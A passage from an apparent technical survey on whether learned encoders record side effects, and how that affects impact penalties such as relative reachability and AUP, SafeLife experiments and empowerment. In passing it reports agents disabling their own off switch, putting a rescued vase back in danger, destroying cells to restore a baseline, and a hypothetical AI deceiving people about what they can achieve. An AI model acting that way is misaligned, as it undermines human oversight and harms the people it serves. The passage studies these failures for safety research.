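The argument fails because the objective only requires identifying the action, and one consequence is often enough for that. If the robot's action is "drive forward", its change of position identifies the action, and the shards of the vase add no information. The vase room is an easier case because the two routes are separate actions that end in the same place, and the state of the vase distinguishes them. The table shows what must be true for each objective to train the encoder to record the vase.

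| Objective | When it protects the vase's condition |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The shards change enough pixels |
| Inverse dynamics | The data contain both routes, and nothing else reveals which one the robot took |
| State-only prediction | The vase is broken in some of the data and intact in the rest |
| Forward prediction | The same |
| Bisimulation on the task reward | Never, unless the shards affect the reward |
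| Image-text pretraining | Captions mention the damage |

Most of these conditions depend on who collected the data and how. Suppose the robot starts across the room with the vase intact, and the data-collecting policy picks each route half the time. Recording the vase then adds 1 bit of information about the action per crossing. If the policy takes the straight route once in 1,000 crossings, it adds about 0.011 bits. If the data come from a careful person who never hit a vase, it adds nothing, so the safest data collection provides the least training signal for representing damage.

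Forward prediction has the same weakness. Rakelly and colleagues' proof that it is sufficient assumes that the data-collecting policy tries every action and that every state keeps recurring. Breaking a vase that cannot be mended violates the second assumption unless someone replaces the vase. When they repeated the catcher experiment with data from an expert player, features trained on inverse dynamics could still leave out the fruit.

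A model that learns to infer actions from consecutive frames is also not trained to link a broken vase to a lamp that goes out ten minutes later. Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *MotionJEPA* that inverse dynamics may be poorly suited to such delays. The agent also never affects some things during training. If nobody slept in the next room while the data were collected, no action woke anyone, so the objective did not push the encoder to represent a sleeping person.

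Models trained with inverse dynamics may also lose some information about things the agent controls only indirectly. When Ivashkov and colleagues tested their model on a task in which the agent pushes a block, a linear probe explained 99% of the variation in the agent's own position but only 66% of the variation in the block's orientation, which the agent can change only by pushing. With a rival method that does not use inverse dynamics, the probe explained 93% of the variation in orientation. In another task, though, their model encoded a cube's position almost perfectly, so indirect control alone doesn't cause an object to be dropped from the embedding.

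A biased policy can also add irrelevant information to the embedding. Ivashkov and colleagues point out that the encoder may capture something the agent does not control if it happens to correlate with the agent's actions in the data. Kim describes the general problem in causal terms, noting that a model trained only on observations of what happened cannot, without further assumptions, determine what would have happened under another action. To address this, *Do-JEPA* (2026) adds runs to the data that differ only in the action. In the vase room, this would mean recording both routes from the same starting point. *CF-JEPA* (2026) instead changes the embedding, using inverse dynamics to separate what the agent controls from what it does not, and keeps both parts.

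### Where the 2021 findings stand

The proof that forward prediction is sufficient concerns mutual information, which is very hard to compute for images. Many recent world models use a cheaper substitute. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the vector of the next observation instead of its pixels. Its loss is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual vector:

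‖F(φ(oₜ), aₜ) − φ(oₜ₊₁)‖²

An encoder that gives every observation the same vector makes this loss zero. Designers often prevent that by adding a second term that spreads the vectors out over the training data. The mutual information in forward prediction, H(Zₜ₊₁) − H(Zₜ₊₁ | Zₜ, Aₜ), has two similar parts, the first measuring variety and the second unpredictability. But the spreading term requires a certain amount of variety without specifying what should vary. If every training episode has a different background, the encoder can get all of that variety from the background, which is perfectly predictable because it doesn't change within an episode.

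Sobal and colleagues demonstrated this in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), using three dots in a square with sides of length 1. The agent moved one dot, another moved at random, and the third stayed still during each episode but changed position between episodes. The table gives a linear probe's error in locating each dot.

| Training method | Agent's dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
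|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The JEPA recorded the stationary dot and almost nothing else, and inverse dynamics recorded only the dot the agent moved. Reconstruction did best, in a setting where all three dots were the same size and there was nothing larger in the scene.

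Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) have since proved in *H-JEPA* that no spreading term that depends only on the overall distribution of vectors can rule out this problem. An encoder that reads only the background can satisfy such a term perfectly and also have zero prediction error. Other encoders may also reach zero, so the proof does not show which one training will produce. On DROID, a collection of real robot videos in which the scene changes with every episode, their models learned the background. In the collapsed models, changes within an episode made up only about 1% of the variation in the vectors. Adding inverse dynamics raised this to 12%. In simulations with a fixed camera and background, the models did not need inverse dynamics.

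The 2021 proof still holds, but its guarantee does not extend to a JEPA. The catcher experiments could not have revealed this, because none of their backgrounds stayed fixed within an episode but changed between episodes. Rakelly and colleagues warned that forward prediction with limited capacity might focus on a complex moving background, but in practice a motionless one can be enough to cause this problem.

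Their finding about inverse dynamics has held up well. Karmann and colleagues trained several modern world models on simple games and probed them with powerful networks instead of linear ones. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average. In Pong, where the agent controlled both bats, a model trained with inverse dynamics scored 0.002 for the bats, 1.001 for the ball and 1.002 for the scoreboard. It lost the ball and scoreboard even without an explicit penalty on information like the one in the catcher study. In a golf game, the same method recorded the player's ball but lost the moving obstacles the player has to avoid.

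With its default settings, LeWorldModel, a JEPA with a spreading term, kept the scoreboard in Pong but lost the ball and both bats. Tuning largely fixed this in Pong but not in the two more complicated games. An encoder with random, untrained weights preserved more of the ball and bats than the default model did, so training had removed information that was available at the start. In a game about a jumping dinosaur, the probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps but was back at 1.0 by 20,000. The failure was not visible in the training loss. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that these models have no decoder, so there is no rebuilt image to check either.

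The losses are avoidable, at least in these games. Karmann and colleagues subtracted each frame from the next and trained the encoder to predict an embedding of the difference. With this addition, every feature in all three games scored below 0.1.

A remedy of this kind can cause the embedding to miss other features instead. In *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, Zhao, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found the same drift towards static features in models that control robot arms. They gave changes over time twice the weight of the constant part and left image patches that hardly changed out of the prediction loss. Patches showing a vase standing on a shelf would be among those left out. Success on a test with unfamiliar conditions rose from 30.4% to 36.9%, and the embeddings recorded the speeds of the arm and the objects it handled more accurately. The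 probes used to compare these remedies measured only speeds, so they cannot show whether the embedding lost information about objects at rest.

Models that describe a scene as a set of separate objects may also lose important details. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (2025) reports that one such model generally rebuilt images better than DreamerV3 but was less useful for learning to lift a block. The authors suspect that its object descriptions blur together when the objects touch, which is also when damage tends to happen. Some object-based models start from the features of DINO, an image encoder trained to give similar outputs for different crops of a picture. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) notes that these models also miss what DINO's features leave out.

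Object size also affects what video models retain. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tested this with a ball that goes out of sight. VideoMAE learns by filling in missing pixels. In its predictions, a ball 32 pixels wide lasted about 0.3 seconds, a 16-pixel ball faded sooner, and smaller balls did not appear at all. The test examines the model's output, so the encoder may have kept information about a ball that the decoder failed to draw.

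Large video encoders also keep some fine detail. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) found that the frozen features of V-JEPA 2 retain subtle contact cues that help distinguish real actions from pretended ones, and that they handle hidden objects better than some models trained specifically for that task. It is less certain whether these features would register a broken vase, since *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) reports that it remains unclear how V-JEPA 2 encodes changes in an object's state.

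## Impact measures and the SafeLife experiments

An encoder that drops the state of a vase does harm only if something relies on the encoder to detect that the vase broke. Impact measures are the clearest case because they exist to detect such changes. Their designers first used variables chosen by hand, then tried counting what an agent could still reach or achieve, and turned to learned embeddings when environments became too large for either method.

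### A world where the AI never came on

Armstrong and Levinstein gave their AI the utility function

U = u − μR

where u rewards the task, R penalises impact and μ sets the weight of the penalty. They put a ceiling on u but not on R, so that no amount of success at the task can pay for unlimited impact. Their baseline is a world in which the AI never came on. To give that world a real probability, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. Write X for the event that the signal gets through and ¬X for the event that it does not. With V_w as the vector of chosen variables in world w, one version of the penalty is

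R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Because the measure compares probabilities, it does not penalize the AI for consequences nobody could have predicted. In one example, an AI serves apricots for breakfast to a capricious voter, who votes for Alice partly because of them and so decides an election. The effect is large, but many small events could have changed the result of such a close election, so the breakfast should not count as high impact.

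The measure then depends on which variables are in V. The AI's own electricity consumption has to be left out because it would immediately reveal whether the AI was on. The whole county's consumption is acceptable because the AI's share could be lost in the noise. In their survey of impact penalties, Lindner and colleagues credit the proposal with stressing a "semantically meaningful state representation". But Armstrong and Levinstein rely on the number and variety of the variables, and require little of any single one. For example, the closing numbers of a stock exchange could be defined as the signal on a certain wire, and the variable would still be usable in a world where the exchange did not exist and the wire carried noise.

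However, adding variables to the vector can make R smaller by splitting the worlds more finely. Suppose that without the AI the vector is equally likely to take any of a million values, and with the AI it is equally likely to take any of a different million. The two sets of values don't overlap, yet no single value's probability changes by more than one in a million, so R is 0.000001. Summing the differences instead of taking the largest would fix this, and Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum as only one of several options.

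They also sketched a version in which the designer chooses a large set of utility functions instead of a list of variables. The test is whether learning that the AI was switched on would change the expected score of any of these functions. The set should include a close enough approximation of whatever people may care about, plus other functions to cover gaps, and they suggest that the AI itself might help choose it.

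### Counting the states an agent can still reach

Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that needed no predefined features. The simplest candidate checks whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. They rejected it because breaking one vase already makes the baseline unreachable, so breaking another ninety-nine costs nothing extra. Their alternative, *relative reachability*, looks at every state x and asks how much harder it has become to get there:

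d(s, b) = (1/|𝒮|) Σₓ max(Reach(b, x) − Reach(s, x), 0)

Here b is the baseline state, |𝒮| is the number of states, and Reach(s, x) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from s to x by the best route. When γ = 1, Reach(s, x) is the probability that the agent ever reaches x.

In the vase room, suppose that γ = 1 and the robot can keep moving after it has crossed. It can reach all four states from the baseline and still can after walking round the vase, so the penalty for the long route is 0. After walking straight across, it can no longer reach the two states with an intact vase, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. The robot therefore goes round at any weight above 0.2. The distance penalty on the same full description protected the vase only up to a weight of 0.9, because it also penalized the robot for crossing the room.

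Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in grid worlds small enough to handle every state separately. In one of them, the agent must push a box out of its way. Pushing the box down traps it in a corner permanently, while pushing it right takes slightly longer but leaves it movable. Neither push lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so the simple penalty was the same for both, and the agent took the shorter route and trapped the box. With relative reachability, it pushed the box right.

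The choice of baseline also matters. In another test, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward for lifting the vase off. If the baseline is a world in which the agent had done nothing from the start, a rescued vase can count as a deviation, and several agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, removed the incentive to put it back.

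The researchers left open how to weight the states. If every state gets equal weight, the penalty depends on how the description divides the world into states. Suppose a vase can stand in any of nine places while intact, and the description has one more state for "broken". Breaking the vase removes nine of ten possibilities, a penalty of 0.9. If the description instead distinguishes 90 arrangements of the shards, all of which the robot could produce by sweeping, breaking the vase removes nine of 99 possibilities, a penalty of about 0.09. The damage is the same, but the penalty is about nine tenths lower because the description records the shards in more detail.

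Equal weights also mean that each repetition of the same damage adds less to the penalty. In a room with ten vases, each either intact or broken, breaking the first halves the number of states the robot can reach, and breaking the second halves it again. The first breakage adds 0.5 to the penalty and the tenth adds less than 0.001. The measure distinguishes one broken vase from ten, as its designers intended, but a robot that has already broken several has little reason to avoid breaking the rest.

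### From reachable states to attainable rewards

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces the states in this sum with reward functions. Alexander Turner and two co-authors introduced it in small grid worlds, and Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation, collects that work and its sequels. The agent receives

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/|𝓡|) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

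where 𝓡 is the set of auxiliary rewards, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total the agent could collect under the i-th of them after taking action a, and "no-op" means doing nothing for one step. If 𝓡 contains one reward per state, paid for reaching that state, the sum comes close to relative reachability.

The absolute value penalizes the agent for gains in ability as well as losses. This affected the results when Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable their own off switch. With a do-nothing baseline, agents penalized only for lost reachability or value disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone.

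AUP penalizes easily reversible actions only lightly. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can move between two states in either direction within k steps, the states' values differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) under any reward function with values between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.97, as in their experiments, that limit is 1 for states a single step apart. If a loss is permanent, the difference can reach about 33.

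The designer does not have to put the right reward into 𝓡. In the early grid worlds, the auxiliary rewards were random numbers attached to observations, and they still made agents careful. The vase room suggests why. If each of its four states has a random reward and the robot is very patient, only the best state it can settle in matters. Breaking the vase leaves two of the four states within reach. Half the time, the best of the four is one of the two lost, so the attainable value falls and the reward detects the breakage. With five independent random rewards, the chance that all of them miss it is 1 in 32.

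### Is the world state the wrong thing to compare?

Turner argued for this change on the forum LessWrong, under the username TurnTrout. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), Turner wrote that asking which things are impactful is a mistake, because people then slide into the easier question of how different two states of the world are. Turner asked readers to find events that feel important although hardly any object has changed its identity, or the reverse. The suggested answers include losing your keys, getting locked in a room and failing a crucial exam, all of which change what a person can go on to do. On this view, an event has an impact on someone if it changes how well they can get what they want, and a physical difference is necessary for that but not sufficient.

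Several commenters disagreed. Ricardo Meneghin replied that no real agent computes distances between complete descriptions of the universe. A real agent uses an internal representation, and if the agent is useful, that representation will ignore displaced air and give weight to people, if only because they could affect its plans. He argued that such an agent would supply a sensible impact measure "for free". The training results in the previous section count against this. An agent represents what its training made useful, which includes people who might get in its way but not necessarily a vase that doesn't affect its reward.

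Another commenter, riceissa, objected that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values and concepts to know how much an action affects what people can achieve, whereas a difference between states seems easier to compute. Matthew Barnett answered that the auxiliary rewards need not be exactly right, because maximising a slightly wrong reward may be catastrophic but preserving the ability to pursue it probably is not. AUP had also tended to preserve the correct reward's value even when 𝓡 did not contain it. TurnTrout added that the theory describes why people find things impactful but does not yet specify what to build.

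John Wentworth raised a problem that would remain even with perfect knowledge of people's values. What people want depends on how they picture the world, and parts of that picture may not correspond to anything real. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, it is unclear what it would mean to preserve their ability to achieve this. An AI that preserved only what people *expect* to achieve would have a reason to deceive them. TurnTrout agreed and gave another example, in which an AI distracts someone who is about to realise that they are driving off a cliff, because realising it would lower their estimate of what they can achieve.

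The post itself concedes that a description of the world will do only "as long as it lets you represent what you care about", and this matters more here than any of the objections. Beyond that, the description only has to avoid being ridiculous, such as by treating everything as a single state. An embedding with a blind spot fails the first requirement. Attainable utility changes what an impact measure computes from its description of the world, but the measure still needs that description.

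How much trouble this causes depends on where the auxiliary rewards come from. In a grid world with dozens of states, a designer can attach a random number to each state, so that any two states have different rewards. Somebody has still decided what counts as a state, so the arithmetic about shards applies here too. With billions of states, learning the value of such a reward would take an impossible amount of experience, because one state's reward can't be predicted from another's. The reward has to be some simpler function of the observation, and an encoder is one way to get it. AUP thus moves the choice of representation into the auxiliary rewards. Lindner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about values. They argue that AUP can distinguish good effects from bad ones only if someone designs value functions that do so, which they regard as an open problem.

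Turner's dissertation later restated the task as a game between a person and an AI. The AI acts for a while without knowing its objective, and then the person reveals it. The AI's best strategy is to maximise its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. This range corresponds to 𝓡. If no objective in the range involves the vase, the AI has no reason to keep the vase intact.

### A game with something to break

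*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced SafeLife, the game in which Turner and colleagues tested AUP with an encoder. It takes place on a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent moves around, adding and removing living cells. Depending on the level, it earns points for filling marked squares with new cells or for clearing away red ones. Nearby green patterns don't affect its reward. Many are fragile, and because cells next to the agent freeze, it can wreck a moving pattern by walking past. Some levels also contain *spawners*, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

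To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley run the level forward without the agent and sample 1,000 states, then sample another 1,000 after the agent's run ends. For each type of cell, they compute how often it occupied each square in each sample. The score is the least total "work" needed to turn one pattern of frequencies into the other by moving cells. Sampling many states keeps most random fluctuation from counting as damage.

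The benchmark's safety score counts only green cells, and the researchers insist that nobody may use this fact in training. A penalty has to treat all colours alike, or the agent would only learn to pass the test. Their own baseline penalty did so, penalising the agent by a fixed amount for every cell that differed from its starting value, apart from the goals and the agent's own square. They also published scores for yellow cells. Each figure in the table is a fraction of the maximum possible, averaged over 100 levels that contained spawners and required the agent to remove red cells.

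| Penalty per changed cell | Task performance | Damage to green | Change to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

With a mild penalty, side effects in the green column fell a little, with a small loss in performance, but those in the yellow column rose tenfold from a level that random variation alone would produce. The agent was destroying newly spawned cells to bring the board back towards its starting condition, and Wainwright and Eckersley note that such an agent would rather destroy the spawners than let them work. The problem was using the starting state as the baseline, not an embedding, since the penalty was computed directly from the cells. The example shows that a score for one kind of side effect can hide a large increase in another.

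### One number as the auxiliary reward

Turner and colleagues first had their AUP agent act at random for 100,000 steps, collecting an image at each step. They trained a variational autoencoder with a one-dimensional embedding on these images and used the encoder's output, one number per image, as the only auxiliary reward. They then trained a separate network for a million steps to learn this reward's values. Finally, they froze that network and trained the agent for another 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the AUP penalty, gradually raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1.

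They compared this agent with several others:

- An unpenalised agent trained with PPO, the standard algorithm that the AUP agent also used.
- An unpenalised agent trained with DQN, another standard algorithm.
- An AUP agent whose auxiliary reward was a *random projection*, a weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image with weights drawn at random.
- An agent that paid for every cell that differed from the initial state, much like the baseline penalty of Wainwright and Eckersley.

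The agent creates cells in "append" tasks and removes them in "prune" tasks. Levels marked "still" have no spawners, unlike those marked "spawn". For each task, the researchers generally used four sets of eight levels, with up to five training runs per set. They evaluated each agent on the levels it had trained on. The table gives the damage to green cells relative to the damage caused by the unpenalised PPO agent.

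| Task | AUP with encoder | AUP with random projection | Penalty on changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | As much damage as DQN | Little damage, but less reward than AUP |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% | About 100% | Much less damage than AUP, but less reward |
| append-still | 63% | Slightly more than AUP | Less damage than AUP, but less reward |
| append-spawn | 39% | 52% | Usually no reward at all |

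AUP reduced damage on all four tasks. It earned more reward than the PPO agent on append-still-easy and append-spawn, about as much on prune-still-easy, and less on append-still. This is a strong result for a method that was given no information about green cells.

The penalty on changed cells uses no embedding, so it has no blind spot of that kind. On two of the three tasks without spawners, it protected the green cells better than AUP did. Turner and colleagues explain that when nothing on the board changes by itself, the number of changed cells strongly correlates with damage to green ones. With spawners on the board, the agent trained with this penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. This is the problem of the dust in the vase room on a larger scale, because the penalty also counts changes that are worth ignoring.

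The encoder and random projection agents differed in their penalties as well as their representations, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the representation. Both representations reduce an image to one number, so each gives the same value to an enormous number of different boards, though the two group the boards differently. The trained encoder did clearly better on append-still-easy, and Turner and colleagues suggest that it gave the reward more structure. But the settings in the paper's appendix raise λ to 0.1 for the encoder and keep it at 0.001 for the random projection, and nothing ensures that the two rewards were on the same scale. The random projection's weaker results may partly reflect a weaker penalty. The paper is also inconsistent about the random projection's results on append-spawn, describing them as extremely poor in one sentence and as matching AUP on reward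 and removing 48% of the damage in another. The discussion at the end agrees with the better result.

The researchers hypothesize that a single number can protect patterns it could not describe because destroying patterns lowers the attainable value of many reward functions at once, so almost any one of them will reflect the loss. If the encoder's output rose with the number of living cells in view, for example, it would not distinguish a green cell from a grey one. But an agent that wiped out a stable pattern would have fewer living cells to collect reward from later, so the auxiliary value would fall. This is the case in which a change that φ drops still shows up in the values. The paper does not report what the number represented, so the hypothesis remains untested.

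The image preprocessing gives a further reason to doubt that it represented green cells as such. To make the images manageable, the researchers averaged neighbouring pixels and converted colours to brightness before passing them to the encoder. Colours of equal brightness therefore became identical in the observation, before any embedding was computed. The agent's policy learned from the game's internal description instead. The paper does not make clear which of these two inputs the auxiliary value network used. If it used the brightness images, it could not distinguish boards that differed only in such colours, even when their futures differed.

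### Longer embeddings, more damage

On append-still-easy, the researchers also varied the embedding size (1, 4, 16 or 64 dimensions) and the number of training levels (8, 16, 32 or unlimited). They turned embeddings with more than one dimension into a reward by taking a weighted sum with random positive weights.

For most numbers of levels, agents with longer embeddings did *more* damage, which suggests that the damage did not come mainly from what the embedding left out. A 16-dimensional embedding showed more potential when every episode took place on a new level, where it might reduce damage considerably without reducing reward. With a one-dimensional embedding, reward fell as the number of levels grew, and Turner and colleagues speculate that a single number could not encode so many different boards.

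This does not show that short embeddings have fewer blind spots. The researchers found that rewards built from longer embeddings were harder to learn, so the value network's estimates were presumably worse. AUP subtracts one estimate from another, and if both are poor, much of the penalty is noise. Lengthening the embedding therefore changed both how much information it could hold and how well the agent could estimate the resulting values, and the experiment measured only the combined effect. A longer embedding may have registered more kinds of damage and still produced a less accurate penalty.

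In the early grid worlds, adding more auxiliary rewards reduced side effects, and one of those worlds needed about five for good performance. In SafeLife, one was enough, and performance was poor with more than two. The researchers could not explain why. In the vase room, each extra random reward halves the chance of missing the breakage, but that calculation assumes exact values. When the values are estimated, each extra reward also adds its own estimation errors.

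AUP may also have succeeded for reasons unrelated to detecting damage. Once the penalty began, the agent learned faster than the PPO agent had, and Turner and colleagues wondered whether the penalty acted as a *shaping reward*, an extra signal that guides an agent towards its task. Some of the reduction in damage could then come from more competent play. The size of the effect also varied. The default settings left 27.8% of the damage in the main comparison and just over half in this one, and the appendix suggests that results depended on which levels were in the set.

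All of these results measure only damage to green cells. Wainwright and Eckersley's agent attacked the yellow cells because it had an incentive to restore the starting board. AUP lacks that incentive because it compares each action with doing nothing, but the paper gives no yellow scores to confirm this. To isolate the embedding's effect, researchers could train one encoder on ordinary images and another on images with the green cells painted out, keeping everything else the same. If both agents spared the green cells equally, the learned values would explain the result rather than the embedding.

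### Future tasks and five-number codes

A later measure used learned embeddings in a different place. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the observation that side effects matter because somebody may want the agent to do something else in the same surroundings afterwards. A robot that has broken the vase cannot later put flowers in it. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for the tasks it could still do:

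r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

Each future task i is to reach one goal state, F(i) is the task's probability, and Vᵢ(s) is the value of starting it from s. The constant β sets the weight of future tasks, and D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that. The researchers made every state equally likely as a goal. With a do-nothing baseline in a predictable environment, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, so they also depend on how finely the description divides the world. The researchers suggest learning F from human feedback instead.

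They computed the values exactly where they could and also trained a network to estimate them. One half of the network encodes the current state as five numbers, and the other half does the same for the goal state. The estimate depends only on how well the two codes match. If two current states receive the same code, the network estimates that every future task is equally achievable from both, so the estimates give the agent no reason to avoid moving from one to the other. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

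| Environment | No extra reward | Exact values | Learned values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase on the shortest path | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| A box near a corner | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes and two coins | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes and three coins | 3 | Out of memory | 1.04 |

This is closer than SafeLife to a comparison with and without an embedding, because the exact version is available as a reference. The learned version allowed 12% of the side effects in the simplest room and about 35% in the most complicated one. Aliased codes could explain this, but so could other differences between the versions. The agents with learned values used a lower discount factor and had to earn only 90% of the task reward when the researchers chose β, and on the two-coin task they trained for a tenth as many episodes. The researchers had also tried codes of 10 and 50 numbers before settling on five, so the code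 being too small is not the obvious explanation.

### Inferring wishes through learned features

An intact vase in a lived-in room is evidence that its owner wants it intact, since the owner could have broken it at any time. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into an algorithm that works with learned features. The algorithm assumes the owner's reward has the form θ·φ(s), where φ is the encoder of a variational autoencoder and θ is a list of weights, and searches for the weights that best explain the state of the room.

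The algorithm simulates backwards from the observed state to find out what the person must have done. It then simulates forwards from that past, with a person who acts on the current guess at θ, and adjusts the guess in proportion to

(total of φ over the backward run) − (total of φ over the forward run)

Suppose the current guess is that the person wants the vase broken. The vase is broken in the forward run and intact in the backward run, so the adjustment lowers the reward for breaking it. If φ drops the vase, neither total reflects its condition. Unless breaking the vase affects something else that φ keeps, the difference between the totals is zero and the algorithm learns nothing about what the person wants, even if it is clear from the room.

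Training the encoder on the same evidence would not solve this. Lindner and colleagues point out that a single state contains too little information to show which features matter, and that a network trained this way might learn to reward only the exact state it had seen. The features have to come from other data, and their quality depends on how people collect those data.

For the side-effect tests, which took place in grid worlds including a room with a vase, the researchers used only features that earlier work had defined by hand. They did not expect an encoder to learn the right ones. In the vase room, for instance, two of the features are doors, which are just particular locations with nothing to mark them as important.

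They tried the learned features on simulated bodies instead. From one snapshot of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, the algorithm learned to balance fairly well. From ten snapshots of a cheetah running forwards, it reached about half the score of an agent trained on the true reward. A much simpler method, which rewards states whose embeddings resemble the average snapshot, did better at running backwards and reached 96% of the true-reward agent's score. The embedding evidently kept posture and speed, which describe most of a running cheetah's state. These simulations contain no other objects that the cheetah could break.

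## Empowerment computed through a learned representation

Impact measures deal with what an agent has changed, while power measures deal with what someone could change if they chose to. The best known power measure is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is based on *channel capacity*, a term from communications engineering for the most information a sender can get through a channel. The agent sends a message by choosing actions, and a receiver reads it from the state of the world some steps later. If every choice leads to the same state, no information gets through and the agent's empowerment is zero.

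Later work often replaces sequences of actions with *skills*, a numbered set of policies that the agent could commit to. Bastankhah and colleagues define the empowerment of a starting state s₀ as

E(s₀) = max over p(z | s₀) of I(Z; S⁺ | s₀)

Here Z is the skill, S⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time, and p(z | s₀) is the probability of picking skill z. The maximum is over all choices of p(z | s₀). Treating the person's four actions in the vase room as skills gives the same 2 bits of control as before.

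### A network that guesses the skill

The exact calculation needs p(z | s₀, s⁺), the probability that the agent used skill z, given that it started in s₀ and ended in s⁺. In a large environment nobody can work this out, so researchers train a network called a *discriminator* to estimate it. Write q(z | s₀, s⁺) for the estimate. The definition of mutual information gives

I(Z; S⁺ | s₀) = E[log (p(z | s₀, s⁺) / p(z | s₀))]

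Multiplying the fraction by q/q splits the logarithm into two parts:

E[log (q(z | s₀, s⁺) / p(z | s₀))] + E[log (p(z | s₀, s⁺) / q(z | s₀, s⁺))]

The second part is the average of a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the estimate is from the truth. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the estimate is exactly right. Dropping it leaves the *variational lower bound*:

I(Z; S⁺ | s₀) ≥ E[log (q(z | s₀, s⁺) / p(z | s₀))]

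Researchers can estimate the right-hand side by picking a skill, running it, and recording how much probability the discriminator assigned to that skill. The table applies the bound to the person with four skills, using base-2 logarithms.

| Discriminator | Estimated control |
|---|---|
| Reads the whole state and guesses correctly | 2 bits |
| Reads position only and gives the two remaining skills 0.5 each | 1 bit |
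| Reads position only and gives them 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.26 bits |

More training can correct the overconfidence in the last row, but it cannot raise the estimate above 1 bit if the discriminator reads only the person's position. A discriminator that reads the outcome through features ψ(s⁺) can reach at most I(Z; ψ(S⁺) | s₀), which cannot exceed the true value, by the data-processing inequality. The features therefore determine which outcomes count as different. If they leave out the vase, crossing the room counts as the same skill whether or not the vase is broken.

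The omission may also reinforce itself. Most methods fix how often the agent tries each skill and train the skills to raise the bound while the discriminator is still learning. Differences between skills that the discriminator can't detect don't raise the bound. If the early features omit the vase, training doesn't encourage the skills to affect it differently, and the discriminator then gets little training data in which the vase's condition reveals the skill.

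### Forward and backward representations

The discriminator takes two states as input: the agent's starting state and the state it ended up in. Bastankhah and colleagues use a separate encoder for each, so the estimate becomes q(z | φ(s₀), ψ(s⁺)). They call φ the forward representation and ψ the backward one. Their theory concerns *minimal* representations, in which two states have the same vector if and only if replacing one with the other never changes the correct probabilities of the skills.

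In the earlier examples, the forward representation ignores the colour of a maze's walls, and the backward representation, ψ, merges a locked door with an open one. Chance alone determined whether the door was locked, so its condition gives no information about which skill the agent used. But a measure that compared the two states only through ψ would miss how much more the agent can do when the door is open.

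The forward representation also ignores how the controls are labelled. In one version of a game, button A makes the player jump and button B makes the player crouch, and in another the buttons are swapped. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the two starting states get the same forward vector, since the same outcomes are available from both. They present this as an advantage, because a skill such as jumping carries over between versions. But the two versions are very different for a person who doesn't know about the swap.

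Most earlier methods use one representation for both the forward and backward vectors. To see how this can reduce measured empowerment, Bastankhah and colleagues calculated exact empowerment in a small environment where two states, b and c, offer the same future but are reached by different skills. When they forced b and c to share a backward vector because they shared a forward one, empowerment at the starting state fell from 0.69 nats (one bit, the value of a single free choice between two outcomes) to 0. The agent could still make that choice, but the discriminator could no longer detect it.

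### What counts as irrelevant to control

The main theoretical result concerns features that are irrelevant to control. Bastankhah and colleagues divide each state into three parts. The agent's actions affect the first part, y. They do not affect the second, w, but w changes what the actions do, as ice on the floor would. The third, e, changes by itself and does not affect the other two, like clouds outside the window. Together, y and w make up the control-relevant part, x.

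At least one empowerment-maximising set of skills provably ignores e completely. The future value of e carries no information about the skill, because e develops in the same way whatever the agent does. Reacting to e doesn't increase empowerment either. For any set of skills that reacts to e, there is a final value of e for which the outcomes reveal most about the skill. Each skill can be replaced with one that ignores e and acts, at each step, with the average probabilities the old skill would have had on the way to that value. Since e does not affect how x moves, the new skills produce the same outcomes as the old ones did when e ended at that value. The new skills may still depend on the time, but an older theorem shows that skills that don't can achieve the same long-run outcomes.

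Other skills that react to e may score equally well. The conclusion that both representations drop e also requires assuming that the agent picks the simplest of the equivalent policies, that the representations are minimal, and that e can reach any of its values from any other.

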